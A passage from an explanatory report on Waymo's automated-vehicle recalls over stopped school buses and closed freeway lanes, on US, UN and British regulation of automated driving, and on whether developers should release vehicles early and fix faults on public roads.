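| How it came to light | A video from Atlanta, police citations and cameras on Austin's school buses | Incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026 |
| What Waymo changed | Updated the software in November 2025 | Restricted freeway driving, then began a software update on 16 June and started returning on 25 June |
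| Whether it returned | Yes, vehicles still passed some stopped buses after the update | Yes, eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November |

Nobody was hurt in the incidents behind either recall, so crash statistics would not have revealed these problems. Much of the evidence about the buses came from outsiders who happened to have cameras. Yet Waymo's vehicles had recognised the buses and stopped for them, so the company's own logs must have shown vehicles stopping for a bus and then moving while its stop arm was still out. A simple automatic search for that sequence could have found the fault after the first few cases. An examiner should ask which sequences a developer searches for and how quickly a match reaches someone who can halt the release.

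Both problems also returned after Waymo believed it had dealt with them, and not always for the same reason. In Austin in January 2026, the vehicle drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, which correcting the prediction software would not have prevented. Because a repair can remove one cause without stopping the behaviour, the developer should have to show that the behaviour has stopped. For the construction zones, that means counting how many closures the updated vehicles met and how many they handled correctly, since three months without an incident is weak evidence if the fleet passed few closures.

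More of these gaps will appear as the service spreads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes vehicles in new cities meeting situations they have no scripted response for. The number of glitches can grow while the rate per mile falls, but each new kind still needs its own repair.

### What authorities require

American vehicle standards were written for human drivers, and Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that those standards did not address automated driving systems. The planned replacement is at an early stage. Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced work on a first national performance standard, with a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of the engineering body SAE. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda lists an advance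 notice on "Performance Assessments". Agencies use advance notices to seek comments before they propose a rule, so a binding standard is probably years away.

Until then, NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong, through investigations and recalls. Its July 2026 letter about emergency scenes set no performance standard. A bill in Congress would require developers to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and to keep vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official notice. NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme under which developers would have reported and disclosed more about their vehicles. The withdrawal is a loss because companies still do not have to report their mileage, and IIHS concluded that the present system cannot monitor a large expansion.

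The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries in Europe and Asia apply, though the United States does not. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. It is unusually specific about outcomes. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is longer than

$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35\text{ seconds}$$

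where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This allows 0.35 seconds to respond and then braking at 6 m/s². At a difference of 10 m/s, the car has to avoid any collision that is more than 1.18 seconds away. Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule turns reasonable care into numbers that anyone can check, but it covers only the situations on its list.

A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. If it takes about seven months to enter into force after the vote, as Regulation 157 did, it would start in January 2027. It relies much more on procedures than Regulation 157 does. Authorities would audit how the developer manages safety, assess its safety case, run tests and require reports once the vehicles are in use. This approach suits systems that keep meeting new situations, but a developer could follow every procedure and still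 choose poor priorities.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that ordinary people can understand. The government planned to put the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027, after pilot services.

| Rules | Position at the end of 2026 | Mainly tests |
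|---|---|---|
| US performance standard | Planned, with no binding requirements yet | Undecided |
| US recalls | In force | Outcomes, after a problem appears |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Outcomes in listed scenarios, with some procedures |
| Broader UN regulation | Not expected to apply before 2027 | Procedures, supported by tests and reports |
| British Act | Law since 2024, full operation planned for 2027 | Outcomes, against a careful driver |

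The British benchmark, a careful driver, is stricter than the average driver used in the crash studies, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. If careful drivers crashed half as often as average, a fleet with 68% fewer crashes than average would have only 36% fewer than careful drivers. The British benchmark also covers harm without a crash, since a careful driver stops for school buses and makes way for ambulances. It does not settle how much delay justifies crossing a double line, because careful drivers disagree about that. None of these rules appears to require developers to publish how their vehicles weigh one person's risk against another's delay, so an examiner has to request a written statement of priorities.

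### Release and repair

Waymo's failures raise the question of whether developers should use public roads to find gaps in their vehicles' behaviour. The best-known argument that they should is in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared a future in which automated vehicles arrive in 2020, 10% safer than human drivers, with one in which they arrive in 2040, nearly perfect. By 2070, the early vehicles save 1.1 million American lives and the late ones 580,000. Early release saves more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios they examined, and in the near term in most of them.

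The result depends on two assumptions. The vehicles have to be safer than people from the first day, and driving on public roads has to make them improve faster. Waymo's record supports the first for injuries on city streets. The second is plausible, but the recalls show that experience does not always lead to a lasting repair. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and thought the right moment was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of the automated vehicle company Nuro at the time, which RAND disclosed.)

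The objection to discovering faults on public roads is that it endangers people who did not agree to the risk. Unlike a passenger who chooses to ride in a Waymo, a child getting off a school bus in Austin has not chosen to be exposed to its software. The child did not agree to the risk from human drivers either, some of whom also pass stopped buses. But the police can fine a human driver, who may then take more care, while a fault in shared software repeats across the whole fleet until the company removes it. The child also benefits from streets that are safer on average, but that does not justify a known danger that the company could easily avoid.

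Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, said in response to the IIHS study that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". This is right for judging overall crash risk, but it would have failed to find specification gaps. The school-bus problem was exposed by single incidents, after millions of miles of crash data had not revealed it.

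The two views conflict less if a pause can be local. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times until it had fixed the fault, and Waymo refused. By Waymo's own figures, its vehicles have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a pause near schools removed 300,000 miles of driving and people made all those trips in ordinary cars, there would be about one extra injury crash. This added harm is a reason not to ground a whole fleet over every fault, but a short local pause is well worth it when a fault endangers children at known places and times. The developer should have to show that the repair works before the vehicles return.
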